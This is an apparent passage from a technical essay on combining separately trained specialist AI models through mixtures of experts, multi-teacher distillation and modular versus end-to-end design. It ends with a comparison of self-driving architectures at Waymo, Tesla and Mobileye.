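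BAR also has the advantage of being larger than the retrained models. It has five feed-forward networks in every layer, compared with one in the retrained models, and its best configuration runs all five for every token. Comparing BAR with a retrained mixture of the same size would show how much of its performance comes from separate training. The BTX experiments suggest that such a mixture would be a strong competitor.

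### Upgrading one expert at a time

The best argument for this approach is that it makes a model easier to maintain, because one expert can be upgraded with little effect on other skills. Morrison and colleagues replaced BAR's code expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning, then retrained the router. The combined model's code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9. Its chat score rose by 1.9 points, and no other category changed by more than half a point. Adding reinforcement learning to the mathematics expert raised the mathematics score by 13.0 points and changed the other categories by at most 1.1 points.

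Separate experts also reduce the compute needed to add skills over time. Suppose a developer adds ten domains one after another, and each takes one unit of compute to train. Separate experts take ten units in total, plus some short router training. Retraining on all the domains so far after every addition takes 1 + 2 + … + 10, or 55 units. The saving depends on the domains arriving one at a time, because a developer who starts with all ten can train on them together once, using ten units. Each BAR expert also takes somewhat more compute to train than an ordinary specialist, since it runs beside the anchor.

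Each new expert adds weights, and it also adds computation for each token unless the router can leave some experts idle. Developers can't simply move the skills to a better base model, because a new anchor requires retraining every expert. New base models appear every few months, so this retraining could cancel much of the saving.

### How failure shows

A dead expert is easy to find by counting how many tokens each expert receives in each domain. In a short BTX run without load balancing, the router sent many tokens to the mathematics expert and very few to the code expert. The model scored 19.5 on HumanEval, the programming benchmark, compared with 27.4 with balancing. But the balanced model scored lower on school mathematics, at 29.8 against 34.6, and its router often sent those problems to the code expert. Spreading tokens evenly across experts does not guarantee that they reach the right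 one.

Reducing the number of active experts is a more demanding check. BAR's mathematics score was 56.2 with all five experts active and 55.1 with four, but it fell to 19.5 with three. Code fell from 48.5 to 16.5 at the same point. The separate mathematics expert had scored 55.8 with only the anchor beside it. If the router reliably chose those two for mathematics problems, the combined model should do about as well with two experts active, but it scored 23.4. BAR keeps its skills only when nearly all its experts are active, and its router has not learned to select the one expert relevant to a problem.

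If the system's score on a composed task exactly matches one specialist's, as it did in the Russian test, the system is switching between its parts. If the system fails without composed examples in the router's training data, the builder can add a few and train only the connections. An improvement would mean that the specialists already had the skills but lacked a way to use them together. The builder should give the base model the same examples, because some of the improvement may come from the examples alone.

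## Distilling separately trained specialists into one model

A mixture of experts keeps every specialist's weights, so it grows with each new skill. Developers can avoid this by using the specialists only as teachers for a single student model. The student learns to behave like the mathematics specialist on mathematics problems and like the programming specialist on programming problems, then runs without them. The usual method is *multi-teacher on-policy distillation* (MOPD). "On-policy" means the student learns from its own answers, which the specialists score token by token.

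### DeepSeek-V4's pipeline

DeepSeek (2026) used this method to build DeepSeek-V4, a pair of open-weight language models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion weights. The developers first trained a specialist for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following. They fine-tuned each specialist on examples from its domain, then trained it with reinforcement learning on rewards for that domain. Simple programs can score work that is easy to verify, but for harder cases a language model graded the answers against written criteria. The developers also trained specialists with different penalties for long answers, which gave the final model three levels of reasoning effort.

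DeepSeek then distilled more than ten specialists into a single model. This step entirely replaced the joint reinforcement learning stage that had trained its previous model across domains. DeepSeek says that, in practice, distillation avoids the performance loss common with weight merging and joint reinforcement learning. Controlled experiments on smaller models show more mixed results.

### One training step

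DeepSeek's student minimizes a weighted sum over the specialists:

loss = Σ wᵢ × D(student ‖ specialist i)

The weight wᵢ reflects the importance of specialist i. D is the *reverse KL divergence*, which measures how far the student's predictions are from the specialist's. At one position in the text it is

D = Σ p(v) × log [p(v) / q(v)], summed over every possible next token v

Here p(v) is the student's probability for token v and q(v) is the specialist's. D is zero when the two agree on every token. It is called "reverse" because it weights each token by the student's probability rather than the specialist's. D therefore rises sharply when the student gives high probability to a token that is unlikely under the specialist, but only slightly when the student leaves out one of several good alternatives. If the specialist is split evenly between two ways to start a proof and the student always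 uses the first, D is only 0.69.

One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from all the domains.
2. Have the student write an answer to each prompt.
3. Give each prompt and answer to the specialist for that domain. At every position, the specialist computes its own probabilities for the next token, without writing anything.
4. Compute D at every position, and change the student's weights slightly to reduce it.

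Suppose the student is partway through a mathematics problem and only three next tokens are plausible. The student gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the specialist gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Then D is 0.6 × log 3 + 0.3 × log(3/7) + 0, or about 0.40. The update makes the first token less likely and the second more likely.

A version that takes less computation uses only the token the student wrote. In the example, this gives 1.10 if the student wrote the first token, −0.85 for the second and 0 for the third. The average is still 0.40, but individual values vary widely. DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable, so it computes the whole sum. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, using only the sampled token lowered the recovery rate from 91.3% to 72.6%.

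When the student learns from its own answers, its training includes its own mistakes. If it only imitates the specialists' answers, it isn't trained to continue after mistakes the specialists wouldn't make. The chained robot skills had the same problem when they started from messy states that their training had not included.

The loss contains no reward, so the student has no independent signal that an answer is right and will also copy a specialist's errors. Each prompt also normally has one teacher, so if a problem needs both mathematics and programming, the loss doesn't combine the two specialists' knowledge. Any ability to combine the skills has to come from the student's shared weights or from a teacher that already has it.

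### Adoption in 2026

Liang and colleagues list Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 among the large models whose developers combined specialists in this way. Two Korean companies, Upstage and Motif Technologies, did the same. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 250 billion weights built from twelve specialists. Three cover reasoning, five agent work and tools, and four preferences and alignment, including safety and knowing when not to answer. Motif's *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven specialists. The company trained six with reinforcement learning and the seventh, for software engineering, with fine-tuning.

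These specialists shared much of their training, so they could already do some of each other's tasks before their separate training began. Upstage fine-tuned one general model on the full range of tasks and trained it with joint reinforcement learning before making the twelve copies. Motif Technologies started all seven specialists from one generally fine-tuned model, then distilled them back into it.

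Upstage also chose not to use a reward during distillation. A reward might have let the student surpass its teachers, but Upstage only wanted it to match those twelve strong specialists. Without a reward, the student needs to write only one answer per prompt instead of a group of answers to compare.

### Merging, joint training and distillation on the same domains

Wu and colleagues compared all three ways of building one model that covers mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and agent work. They used two base models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, one with 4 billion weights and one with 8 billion. The 4B model was released later and is stronger. The averages below cover eight benchmarks. AIME is a mathematics competition, and IFBench tests instruction following.

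| Model | 4B, average | 4B, AIME 2026 | 4B, IFBench | 8B, average | 8B, AIME 2026 | 8B, IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57.0 | 53.1 | 30.3 | 42.0 | 14.6 | 25.9 |
| Specialists, each on its own domain | 63.9 | 58.4 | 49.0 | 53.8 | 39.9 | 42.8 |
| Merging | 63.7 | 61.6 | 41.0 | 53.7 | 43.3 | 37.0 |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 62.3 | 59.0 | 39.8 | 54.6 | 47.2 | 37.9 |
| Distillation | 63.3 | 57.5 | 47.3 | 53.2 | 41.0 | 42.8 |

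The methods' average scores were within 1.4 points of each other on each base model, with merging ahead on the 4B model and joint training ahead on the 8B model. Scores differed more on individual benchmarks. Merging and joint training beat the mathematics specialist but lost much of the instruction-following specialist's gain. Distillation stayed close to the specialists in both skills, and its largest shortfall on any benchmark was 2.7 points, in tool use on the 8B model.

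The difference comes from which domains help one another. Training on mathematics alone raised scores on a science exam by about 5 points, almost as much as training on science did. Science training also raised the AIME 2026 score. Instruction following got no such help from other domains, and on the 4B model its specialist lost 9.8 points on tool use. The domains that helped each other also had more closely aligned task vectors, though all the similarities were small. In one middle layer, the cosine similarity between the mathematics and science vectors was 0.02 on the 4B model and 0.05 on the 8B model, where 1 would mean the same direction. Every pair involving instruction following or agent work was within 0.0023 of zero.

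Merging and joint training let related domains reinforce each other. On the 8B model, joint training beat the mathematics specialist using 25,800 mathematics prompts to the specialist's 38,400. In distillation, the mathematics teacher is not trained on the science data, so the student can gain less from the overlap between the two domains. But instruction following keeps a dedicated teacher and depends less on its share of the data.

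### What each method costs

Training the five 8B specialists took 4,670 GPU-hours. Merging them added only minutes, while distilling them added 899 GPU-hours, for a total of 5,569. Joint training took 3,138 and needed no specialists. The proportions were similar for the 4B model. Distillation therefore takes less compute than joint training if the specialists already exist, and more if they don't. In the runs Wu and colleagues tracked, the student made at least 70% of its total gain in the first 100 of 300 training steps.

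Distillation can use less compute overall if a developer expects to improve the skills one at a time. On the 4B model, an average specialist took 1,044 GPU-hours to train. Retraining one and repeating the 741-GPU-hour distillation would take about 1,785 GPU-hours, compared with 3,042 for a new joint run. The first build takes 2,918 GPU-hours more than joint training, so distillation would use less compute in total by the third update. This assumes that every change would otherwise require a complete new joint run. A developer who can continue the joint training instead would save less compute by distilling.

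### No wider set of solvable problems

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the combined 4B models could solve AIME problems that the base model could not. They sampled up to 32 answers per problem and counted a problem as solved if any answer was correct. With one answer per problem, the specialist and the three combined models beat the base model by 4.5 to 6.9 points. The combined models' advantage shrank as the number of answers grew, and at 32 answers none of them solved measurably more problems than the base model.

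This is what one would expect when the teachers were trained by reinforcement learning from the same base model, because they add few solutions that the base model couldn't already find. Two years of AIME contain only 60 problems, so a small expansion could have gone unnoticed. The problems also test only mathematics. A model might still learn to combine skills on tasks that the base model can't do in 32 attempts.

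### Specialists that have drifted from the base

The specialists in Wu and colleagues' study had been through one stage of reinforcement learning, which tends to keep a model near its starting point. Liang and colleagues studied specialists that had moved further from their starting model. They trained six specialists from an internal model with 35 billion weights, using large-scale fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The specialists covered instruction following, perception, agentic business tasks, business understanding, general reasoning and reasoning within one domain.

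Drift was measured by the overlap between the student's 32 most likely next tokens and the specialist's at the same point in the student's answers. The overlap ranged from 85.5% for perception down to 68.8% for general reasoning. Where it is low, the specialist mostly favors tokens to which the student assigns very little probability, and the student has trouble learning from the specialist.

| Method | Average score | Recovery rate |
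|---|---|---|
| Student before consolidation | 70.10 | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers | 70.48 | 10.7% |
| Plain MOPD | 71.17 | 30.0% |
| TIES, the best merging method | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| IM-MOPD, the best earlier method | 72.95 | 79.8% |
| Liang and colleagues' method | 73.57 | 97.0% |
| Specialists, each on its own skill | 73.67 | 100% |

Plain distillation recovered less than merging did, and it made the student worse at agentic business tasks than before. Liang and colleagues changed four main things:

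- **The starting point.** The student starts from the average of its own weights and all the specialists' weights, which raises the overlap for every skill. Starting from the original student instead lowered recovery from 91.3% to 71.4%.
- **The questions.** The student practises on questions that the specialist answers correctly and the original student doesn't. With random questions, recovery was 77.4%.
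- **The balance between skills.** Every specialist counts equally in the loss. A plain average over all tokens gives the most weight to skills with long answers, and recovery fell to 60.7%.
- **An anchor.** A frozen copy of the starting model acts as another teacher, on questions the original student could already answer. Without it, the student kept drifting and recovery was 60.8%.

These figures describe the main stage of training. A short second stage, aimed at the one skill still far behind, raised recovery from 91.3% to 97.0%. It took 35 GPU-hours, compared with 550 for the main stage.

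The recovery rates make the differences between methods look larger than they are. The six specialists gained an average of only 3.57 points over the student, so recovering 97.0% of that gain instead of 79.8% is a difference of 0.62 points on the benchmarks. The lead was smaller in a second experiment with public models and data, where the new method recovered 97.5% and IM-MOPD 94.1%. The ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the exact gaps between them.

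Distilling on random questions produced a lower distillation loss and a higher overlap than distilling on the selected questions, but a worse model. The student and the specialist already agree on most random questions, so the loss is low even though the student learns little. Developers therefore need to track scores on each skill as well as the loss.

Liang and colleagues test each skill on its own group of benchmarks. Like Wu and colleagues' comparison, this measures whether the student retains each skill, but not whether it can use two specialists' skills together.

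### The test on composed tasks

Wang and colleagues tested this directly. They distilled pairs of skills into Qwen3-8B, then gave it tasks that require both. For example, it learned coding from one set of prompts and the use of long documents from another, then had to answer questions about large collections of code. On the separate skills, the students reached 95.5% to 96.6% of their teachers' average scores. On the composed tasks, they scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher:

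| Skills | Composed task | Base | Distilled | Joint RL | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and tool use | Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 6.6 | 8.1 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| Mathematics and long documents | Average of two long mathematics tests | 53.1 | 55.2 | about 50 | about 73 |
| Coding and long documents | Questions on large code collections (LongBench-v2 Code) | 44 | 44 | 46 | 58 |

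The two approximate figures follow from the published averages and percentage gaps. The students gained 44% of the best teacher's improvement over the base model in the first row, 10% in the second and none in the third. These results are much worse than "18% to 24% below" suggests, because the base model already achieved most of the best teacher's score.

The second row is the clearest case. The student improved at the separate skills, from 83.4 to 95.5 on school mathematics and from 40.5 to 56.2 on long documents, but its score rose by 5 points on one composed test and fell by 1 on the other. In the third row, students that had learned only one of the two skills scored 42 and 40. Learning both skills raised the score, but only back to the base model's level.

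Joint reinforcement learning did no better overall, averaging 26.1% below the best teachers, compared with 23.8% for distillation. It led only on large code collections, probably by a single question, since every score there is a multiple of two, which fits a test of about 50 questions. Wang and colleagues designed the joint training to reach similar scores on the separate skills.

The teachers in these experiments were external models rather than specialists trained from the student's own base, and some could already do the composed tasks well. The experiments therefore show that a student can copy a teacher's separate skills without acquiring its ability to combine them. They don't show what happens when neither teacher can do the composed task, which is the situation someone building separate skills would face. The best teacher is also a demanding standard for a smaller student. Comparing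 the student with its base model avoids that problem, and the gains on composed tasks were small. But in one of the three settings, the separate skills improved by only about 0.5% on average, so the student had little new skill to combine.

A small synthetic experiment gave a better result for composition. Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer network on two arithmetic operations, A and B, and on repetitions of each, but excluded the combinations A-then-B and B-then-A from both distillation and joint training. The distilled students quickly reached about 80% to 90% on the excluded combinations, then stopped improving. Joint reinforcement learning, which followed a short period of fine-tuning, started more slowly but later overtook them. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reward can correct the student where an imperfect teacher can't. The task was deliberately easy enough for the network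 to learn perfectly from direct examples, so the result is weak evidence about large language models.

There is still no experiment that trains specialists from a common base, distils them into one student, and compares that student with a model trained jointly on the same data, using tasks that need skills from two specialists.

### Forgetting, and what removed it

Distillation can also weaken abilities that the base model already had. Wang and colleagues trained mathematics specialists on three collections of problems, combined the specialists, and tested the results on harder competition problems. On those problems, the distilled students scored an average of 11.2 points below the base model, and joint reinforcement learning scored 15.7 points below it.

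The specialists had become worse at the harder problems, so the students might have inherited the loss. To check, Wang and colleagues replaced the specialists with Qwen3-32B, a larger model that is better than the base at those problems. The student came within a point of this teacher on the easier problems but still scored 3.0 points below the base on the harder ones. It fell short there because its training prompts gave it little chance to learn how the teacher handled hard problems.

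Broadening the prompts while keeping the larger teacher removed the forgetting. When 90% of the prompts were school problems and 10% came from OpenR1, a broader collection, the student beat the base model on all five mathematics benchmarks. On the AIME tests, this comparison counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, which is more generous than the average over attempts used in the earlier comparisons. Wang and colleagues did not test the broader prompts on composed tasks, where they might also help.

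Another remedy is to use the base model as the teacher on some prompts. When Wang and colleagues added coding prompts taught this way, the student improved on five of eight tests outside its training range and lost only 0.18 points on school mathematics. This works much like Liang and colleagues' frozen anchor. Wu and colleagues saw no losses on factual recall or long documents, perhaps because their students trained on five domains and on harder problems.

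### Students that beat their specialists

Training a student only to copy its teachers does little to make it surpass them. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, OPRD, that trains the student by ordinary reinforcement learning on rewards for correct answers and uses the specialists only to speed this up. At each token, OPRD measures how reinforcement learning changed the specialist's next-token predictions. It then enlarges the part of the student's own update that lies along that direction, whether that part points the same way as the specialist's change or the opposite way. For example, if the reward alone would produce an update of (2, 1) and the specialist's change points along the first axis, the student makes an update of (3, 1). If the reward produces no update, the specialist has no effect.

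Park and colleagues used four 4B specialists, each trained on one kind of puzzle, to teach one 8B student. The scores for trained students are averages over five points during training:

| Model | Average over four puzzles |
|---|---|
| 8B student before training | 5.0 |
| Four 4B specialists | 44.7 |
| Distillation (MOPD) | 43.1 |
| Joint reinforcement learning, no teachers | 47.7 |
| OPRD | 58.8 |

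The OPRD student beat each specialist on that specialist's puzzle. But the student was twice as large as its teachers, and Park and colleagues also trained four separate 8B students with OPRD, one per puzzle, which averaged 55.2. The training schedules differed, so the comparison is rough, but the separate students achieved most of the combined student's 14-point lead over the specialists. The combined student also received rewards for all four puzzles throughout, so this is joint training with guidance from specialists. The result shows that small specialists can speed up joint training, since the student reached their level in 55% fewer updates. No puzzle required two of the skills, so the result is not evidence about tasks that combine them.

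The robotics evidence is more mixed. Liu, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, combined two 9B planners, one for a robot arm at a table and one for a mobile robot in a kitchen. The planners look at camera images and call tools, while separate controllers, which stay fixed, move the robots. These are success rates in simulation:

| Planner | Table tasks | Long table tasks only | Kitchen tasks | Unfamiliar multi-step kitchen tasks |
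|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model | 62.4% | 31.0% | 36.4% | 10.0% |
| Two separate specialists | 71.0% | 40.0% | 42.8% | 16.2% |
| Weight averaging | 58.5% | 21.0% | 36.0% | 8.8% |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 65.8% | 28.5% | 46.4% | 20.0% |
| Distillation (Robo-MOPD) | 72.9% | 41.5% | 44.8% | 16.2% |

The distilled planner scored only slightly higher than the two specialists, with 15 more successes in 800 table episodes and 5 more in 250 kitchen episodes. With margins this small and a single run for each, it is safer to conclude that it matched the specialists than that it beat them. Its lead over joint training on long table tasks was much larger, with 83 successes to 57 in 200 episodes. A long task usually gives a reward only at the end, so one late mistake makes a whole series of good decisions look bad, but a teacher can score each decision separately.

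In the kitchen, where the specialist was weaker, joint training did slightly better. It also led on the unfamiliar multi-step tasks, with 16 successes to the student's 13 in 80 episodes. The controller that moves the robot wasn't pretrained on these tasks, so they don't test whether the planner can combine two specialists' skills. The student had also picked up its table specialist's habit of giving up voluntarily, usually late in the episode and after repeated failures. It did this in 6.8% of table episodes, compared with 2.6% after joint training.

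### Assembly or a second round of joint training?

The distillation stage is a form of joint training, because it trains one set of weights on prompts from every domain at once, with the specialists' probabilities in place of rewards. In Solar Open 2 and the robot planner, it is a second round of joint training. Liu and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned the student on pooled examples from both robots before distilling. Only the earlier work of finding good behaviour in each domain, using a reward designed for that domain alone, remains separate.

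Developers can therefore build and debug a mathematics specialist without changing the others, but to add its skills to the shared student, they must retrain the student and test every skill again. BAR, the mixture of experts with a replaceable expert for each skill, required retraining only its router. As with any method that combines specialists using pooled data, success at a composed task may come from the shared training rather than from the specialists.

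Developers can also add composed prompts during the shared stage, but choosing a teacher for them is difficult. On a coding problem spread over a long document, the coding specialist may be unreliable because it has never worked with long documents, and the document specialist may not be able to program. The developer can train another specialist on such problems, after which they no longer count as composed tasks, or reward the student directly for solving them. Direct rewards don't require a teacher that can solve the problems, but the student has to solve some of them by itself before it can learn from the rewards.

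## Assembled systems compared with systems trained as a whole

Many AI researchers expect systems trained as a whole to overtake assembled ones, however the parts are joined. They can point to speech recognition, translation, games and driving, where developers have replaced a set of parts with one large network. These cases are far larger than the controlled experiments on merging and distillation, but nobody designed them as experiments, and the network usually differed from the system it replaced in several ways at once.

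### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, who had also helped to develop the theory of options, made the best-known statement of the trend in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually work best, by a large margin, mainly because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers can get results within a few years by building in their own knowledge of the problem, but that knowledge doesn't improve as computers get faster.

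"The Bitter Lesson" contrasts methods that rely on human knowledge with methods that rely on computation. Its argument counts against having a designer decide in advance what the skills are and how they connect, but it bears much less on whether to train the skills separately. A system that used a great deal of computation to discover its own library of skills would be consistent with the essay.

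The usual argument against separate training combines two different problems. Errors add up across fixed interfaces, and the parts never adjust to one another. Suppose a speech recognizer assigns probability 0.55 to "fifteen" and 0.45 to "fifty", but passes only "fifteen" to a translator. From the rest of the sentence, the translator estimates that "fifty" is four times as likely as "fifteen". If it had received both options with their probabilities, it would have compared 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 for "fifty" with 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11 for "fifteen" and chosen "fifty". The interface caused this error, and a builder can fix it without retraining either part by passing on both options with their probabilities.

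The lack of adjustment is harder to fix. A network trained to detect cars gets the same credit for detecting a parked car two streets away as for detecting one about to pull out. If its capacity is limited, it will use some of that capacity on cars that don't affect the driving. It can learn which cars matter only from a training signal that comes from the driving itself.

### Speech recognition and text translation

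Older speech recognizers combined a model of sounds, a pronunciation dictionary and a model of likely word sequences. In 2017, Google researchers trained a single network to turn sound directly into pieces of words, using 12,500 hours of voice searches. It got 5.6% of words wrong, compared with 6.7% for Google's best conventional system. That is a useful but modest reduction in errors of about a sixth.

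Translation systems were built similarly, from a table of matching phrases, a model for reordering them and a model of fluent text in the target language. Google replaced its system with a single neural network in 2016 and reported about 60% fewer errors on simple sentences, as judged by people.

The amount of training data determined which design translated better. In 2017, Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles trained both kinds of system on the same English and Spanish texts. With 0.4 million words, the assembled system scored 16.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and the neural network scored 1.6. The network scored higher only once the training data reached about 15 million words. A builder with little data for the whole task may do better by assembling parts, especially if each part can learn from data that the whole system couldn't use.

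### Dota 2

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI's system chose about 20,000 actions per game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. Many researchers, including some at OpenAI, had thought such long games would require a hierarchy of policies.

OpenAI Five, the system that won, had no such hierarchy. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes a single policy network with about 159 million weights. Identical copies of it controlled the five heroes. It learned by playing against itself, with 80% of games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Many opponents gave up early, but it also won about 99% of the games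 played to the end.

The result shows that hierarchy wasn't necessary, but it doesn't show that a hierarchical system would have done worse, because OpenAI didn't train one for comparison. The training took ten months and 770 petaflop/s-days, equivalent to a machine doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second for 770 days. This fits Nachum and colleagues' finding that hierarchy mainly helps a system explore, since OpenAI Five had enough experience to manage without that help.

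OpenAI Five also learned less on its own than its reputation suggests. Hand-written scripts chose the order in which heroes bought items and abilities, and controlled the courier that delivers items. The network received lists of game data instead of screen images, and the system played only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. The reward included credit for intermediate achievements such as collecting resources, which Berner and colleagues call important for successful training. Developers who train skills separately use intermediate rewards in much the same way, but OpenAI Five used all of its rewards to train one network.

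The team modified the network more than twenty times without retraining it from scratch, which weakens a common argument for modules, that a single large system is too expensive to change. The game and the training code kept changing, and starting again every two weeks would have been too expensive. The team therefore used methods that preserved the network's existing behaviour as far as possible, and carried on training. They switched to a new version of the game eight days before the match against OG.

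### Minecraft

Voyager and Odyssey play Minecraft by calling stored code, but other agents have learned to play from screen images. OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT, 2022) started with about 2,000 hours of play by paid contractors, recorded with their key presses and mouse movements. One network learned to infer these actions from the video and labelled about 70,000 hours of online videos. A second network learned to imitate the labelled play. After reinforcement learning that rewarded each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, this second network found diamonds in 20% of ten-minute games and made the pickaxe in 2.5%.

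DreamerV3 (2023) was the first agent to find diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without data from human play. It learned to predict how the game responds to actions and practised in simulations based on those predictions. Its developers simplified the controls so that crafting an item took a single action. Dreamer 4 (2025) used the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls and learned only from recorded human play. It found diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long games.

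Odyssey's hand-written diamond skill succeeded 92.5% of the time, far better than any of these. But existing software found blocks and paths for it, while the image-based agents had to learn to see, walk and dig. The training data also differed, since VPT learned from tens of thousands of hours of video and Voyager used no video. The scores mostly measure how much of the problem programmers had already solved. A fair test would give a single network and a set of separately trained skills the same controls, images and recordings.

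### Programming and mathematics contests

OpenAI published a cleaner comparison in February 2025. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, it had combined a model called o1-ioi with hand-built strategies. The system split each problem into subtasks, wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, grouped programs that behaved alike, and ranked the groups to choose 50 submissions. A later model, o3, wrote about 1,000 programs per problem and used a much simpler rule to choose the 50. The Codeforces ratings come from simulated contests on a competitive programming site.

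| System | Codeforces rating | Olympiad score, 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi without the strategies | 1807 | 156 |
| o1-ioi with the strategies | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 without the strategies | 2724 | 396 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. The strategies clearly helped o1-ioi, but a better model helped much more. o3 also learned its own strategy during training, often writing a slow, simple program to check the answers of a faster one.

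The table has no row for o3 with the strategies, so we can't tell whether they would still have helped. OpenAI also didn't match the two models' training compute. In o1-ioi, one model wrote all the programs, so the system did not combine separately trained skills. The result supports Sutton's lesson about hand-built knowledge but has little bearing on separate training.

Mathematics offers a closer comparison between specialists and general models. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialist systems on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof had learned to write proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check them. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program that deduces geometric facts. Together they scored 28 out of 42, one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up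 to three days to solve some of them.

A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six 2025 problems, scoring 35 points. They read the problems in English and finished within the contest's four and a half hours. The exam was different from the previous year's, and neither company published its training compute. Specialist systems had also improved. Harmonic's Aristotle, which combined a search for Lean proofs, a language model that proposed lemmas and a separate geometry solver, also solved five problems.

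By late 2026, general models have moved from contest problems to research mathematics, so Olympiad scores are no longer much help in judging which design is better. Separate proof checkers are still used, however, because they can confirm a general model's proof without making the same mistakes.

### Self-driving cars and their modules

The best-known current dispute over assembled systems is about self-driving cars. Traditionally, a perception module finds vehicles, pedestrians and lanes, a prediction module estimates where the vehicles and pedestrians will move, and a planning module chooses a path. According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the self-driving company Waymo, developers once had separate models for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and noticing when a light turns green. Waymo now calls this approach "modular spaghetti" and says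 it becomes impossible to maintain at scale.

Tesla went furthest in the other direction. In early 2024 it released a version of its driving software that, by its own account, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code with neural networks. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* covers a later post by Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work. Elluswamy granted that modular systems may be easier to build and debug at first, according to the post as quoted by the blogger qwagrox. But he argued that the values that guide good driving are hard to write down, and that the interface between perception, prediction and planning is "ill-defined". In one of his examples, a car meets a flock of birds on the road and should wait if they are crossing but go around them if they are just standing there. A list of objects with positions and speeds leaves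 out most of what distinguishes the two cases.

Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, defends the assembled approach. Its *Compound AI* describes a system that coordinates the outputs of several specialized models, each optimized for its own subtask. The company's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, and its chief technology officer, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, have argued for such systems since at least the arrival of Tesla's end-to-end software. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, they argue that end-to-end training only moves "glue code", the hand-written rules that connect the parts, to another place. For example, human drivers often roll through stop signs, so an engineer who doesn't want the car to copy them has to remove those clips from the training data. The rule about stopping is then in the choice of data instead of the program.

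### What Waymo trains together and what it keeps apart

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose components learn together, although people often name Waymo as the leading modular system and Mobileye's slides put it in the same category as Mobileye. One component combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, for fast reactions. Another, built with Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a road that is technically clear. A third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose paths for the car.

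The components pass each other *embeddings*, long lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns for itself. During training, the error signal runs back through every component. The model also produces outputs that people and programs can inspect, such as a list of objects and a map of the lanes. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* concludes that Waymo's commercial cars run a model trained end to end, as Tesla's do.

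In *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Yoshida distinguishes "monolithic" end-to-end systems, in which one network does everything, from "modular" ones, in which several networks have separate jobs but are trained together. Waymo's main model is modular in this sense, unlike the skills discussed so far, which were trained independently.

| Company | How the driving models learn | What stays separate | Main sensors |
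|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | One network, from images to driving commands | Little that the company describes | Cameras |
| Waymo | Several components, trained together | A checker for every proposed path | Cameras, lidar, radar |
| Mobileye | Specialized models, each optimized for a subtask | The models themselves | Mostly cameras |

GM's *Compound AI* (2026) also argues for a structured compromise between separate modules and pure end-to-end learning. Only Mobileye actually defends optimizing each part for its own job.

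Waymo does reject the most extreme alternative, a pure end-to-end system. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that such systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale of operation. This is a rare public report of an end-to-end attempt falling short, from a company with the means to try it properly. But Waymo gave no figures, and Axios notes that the industry standards Waymo wants would benefit Waymo, which has a head start.

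### The case for a separate checker

Waymo adds a validation layer that tests every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that fail. The layer only has to detect bad paths, so it doesn't need to be able to drive well. It is most useful when its mistakes differ from the driving model's.

Suppose the model proposes a dangerous path once every 100,000 miles and the checker misses one in a hundred of them. If their failures are independent, a dangerous path gets through once every 10 million miles. But if half of the dangerous proposals come from scenes that both the model and the checker misread, one gets through about every 200,000 miles, which is only twice the distance without the checker.

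Training a checker separately from the driving model can be an advantage, because training them together would tend to make both miss the same things. Waymo's public descriptions don't make it entirely clear how independent its checker is. Waymo says the driving model's lists of objects make it possible to validate paths, and that the model also produces signals for the validation. If the checker relies on those lists, it may also miss a pedestrian who isn't on them.

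### The evidence from the road

Waymo has the stronger safety record. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports Waymo's own figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

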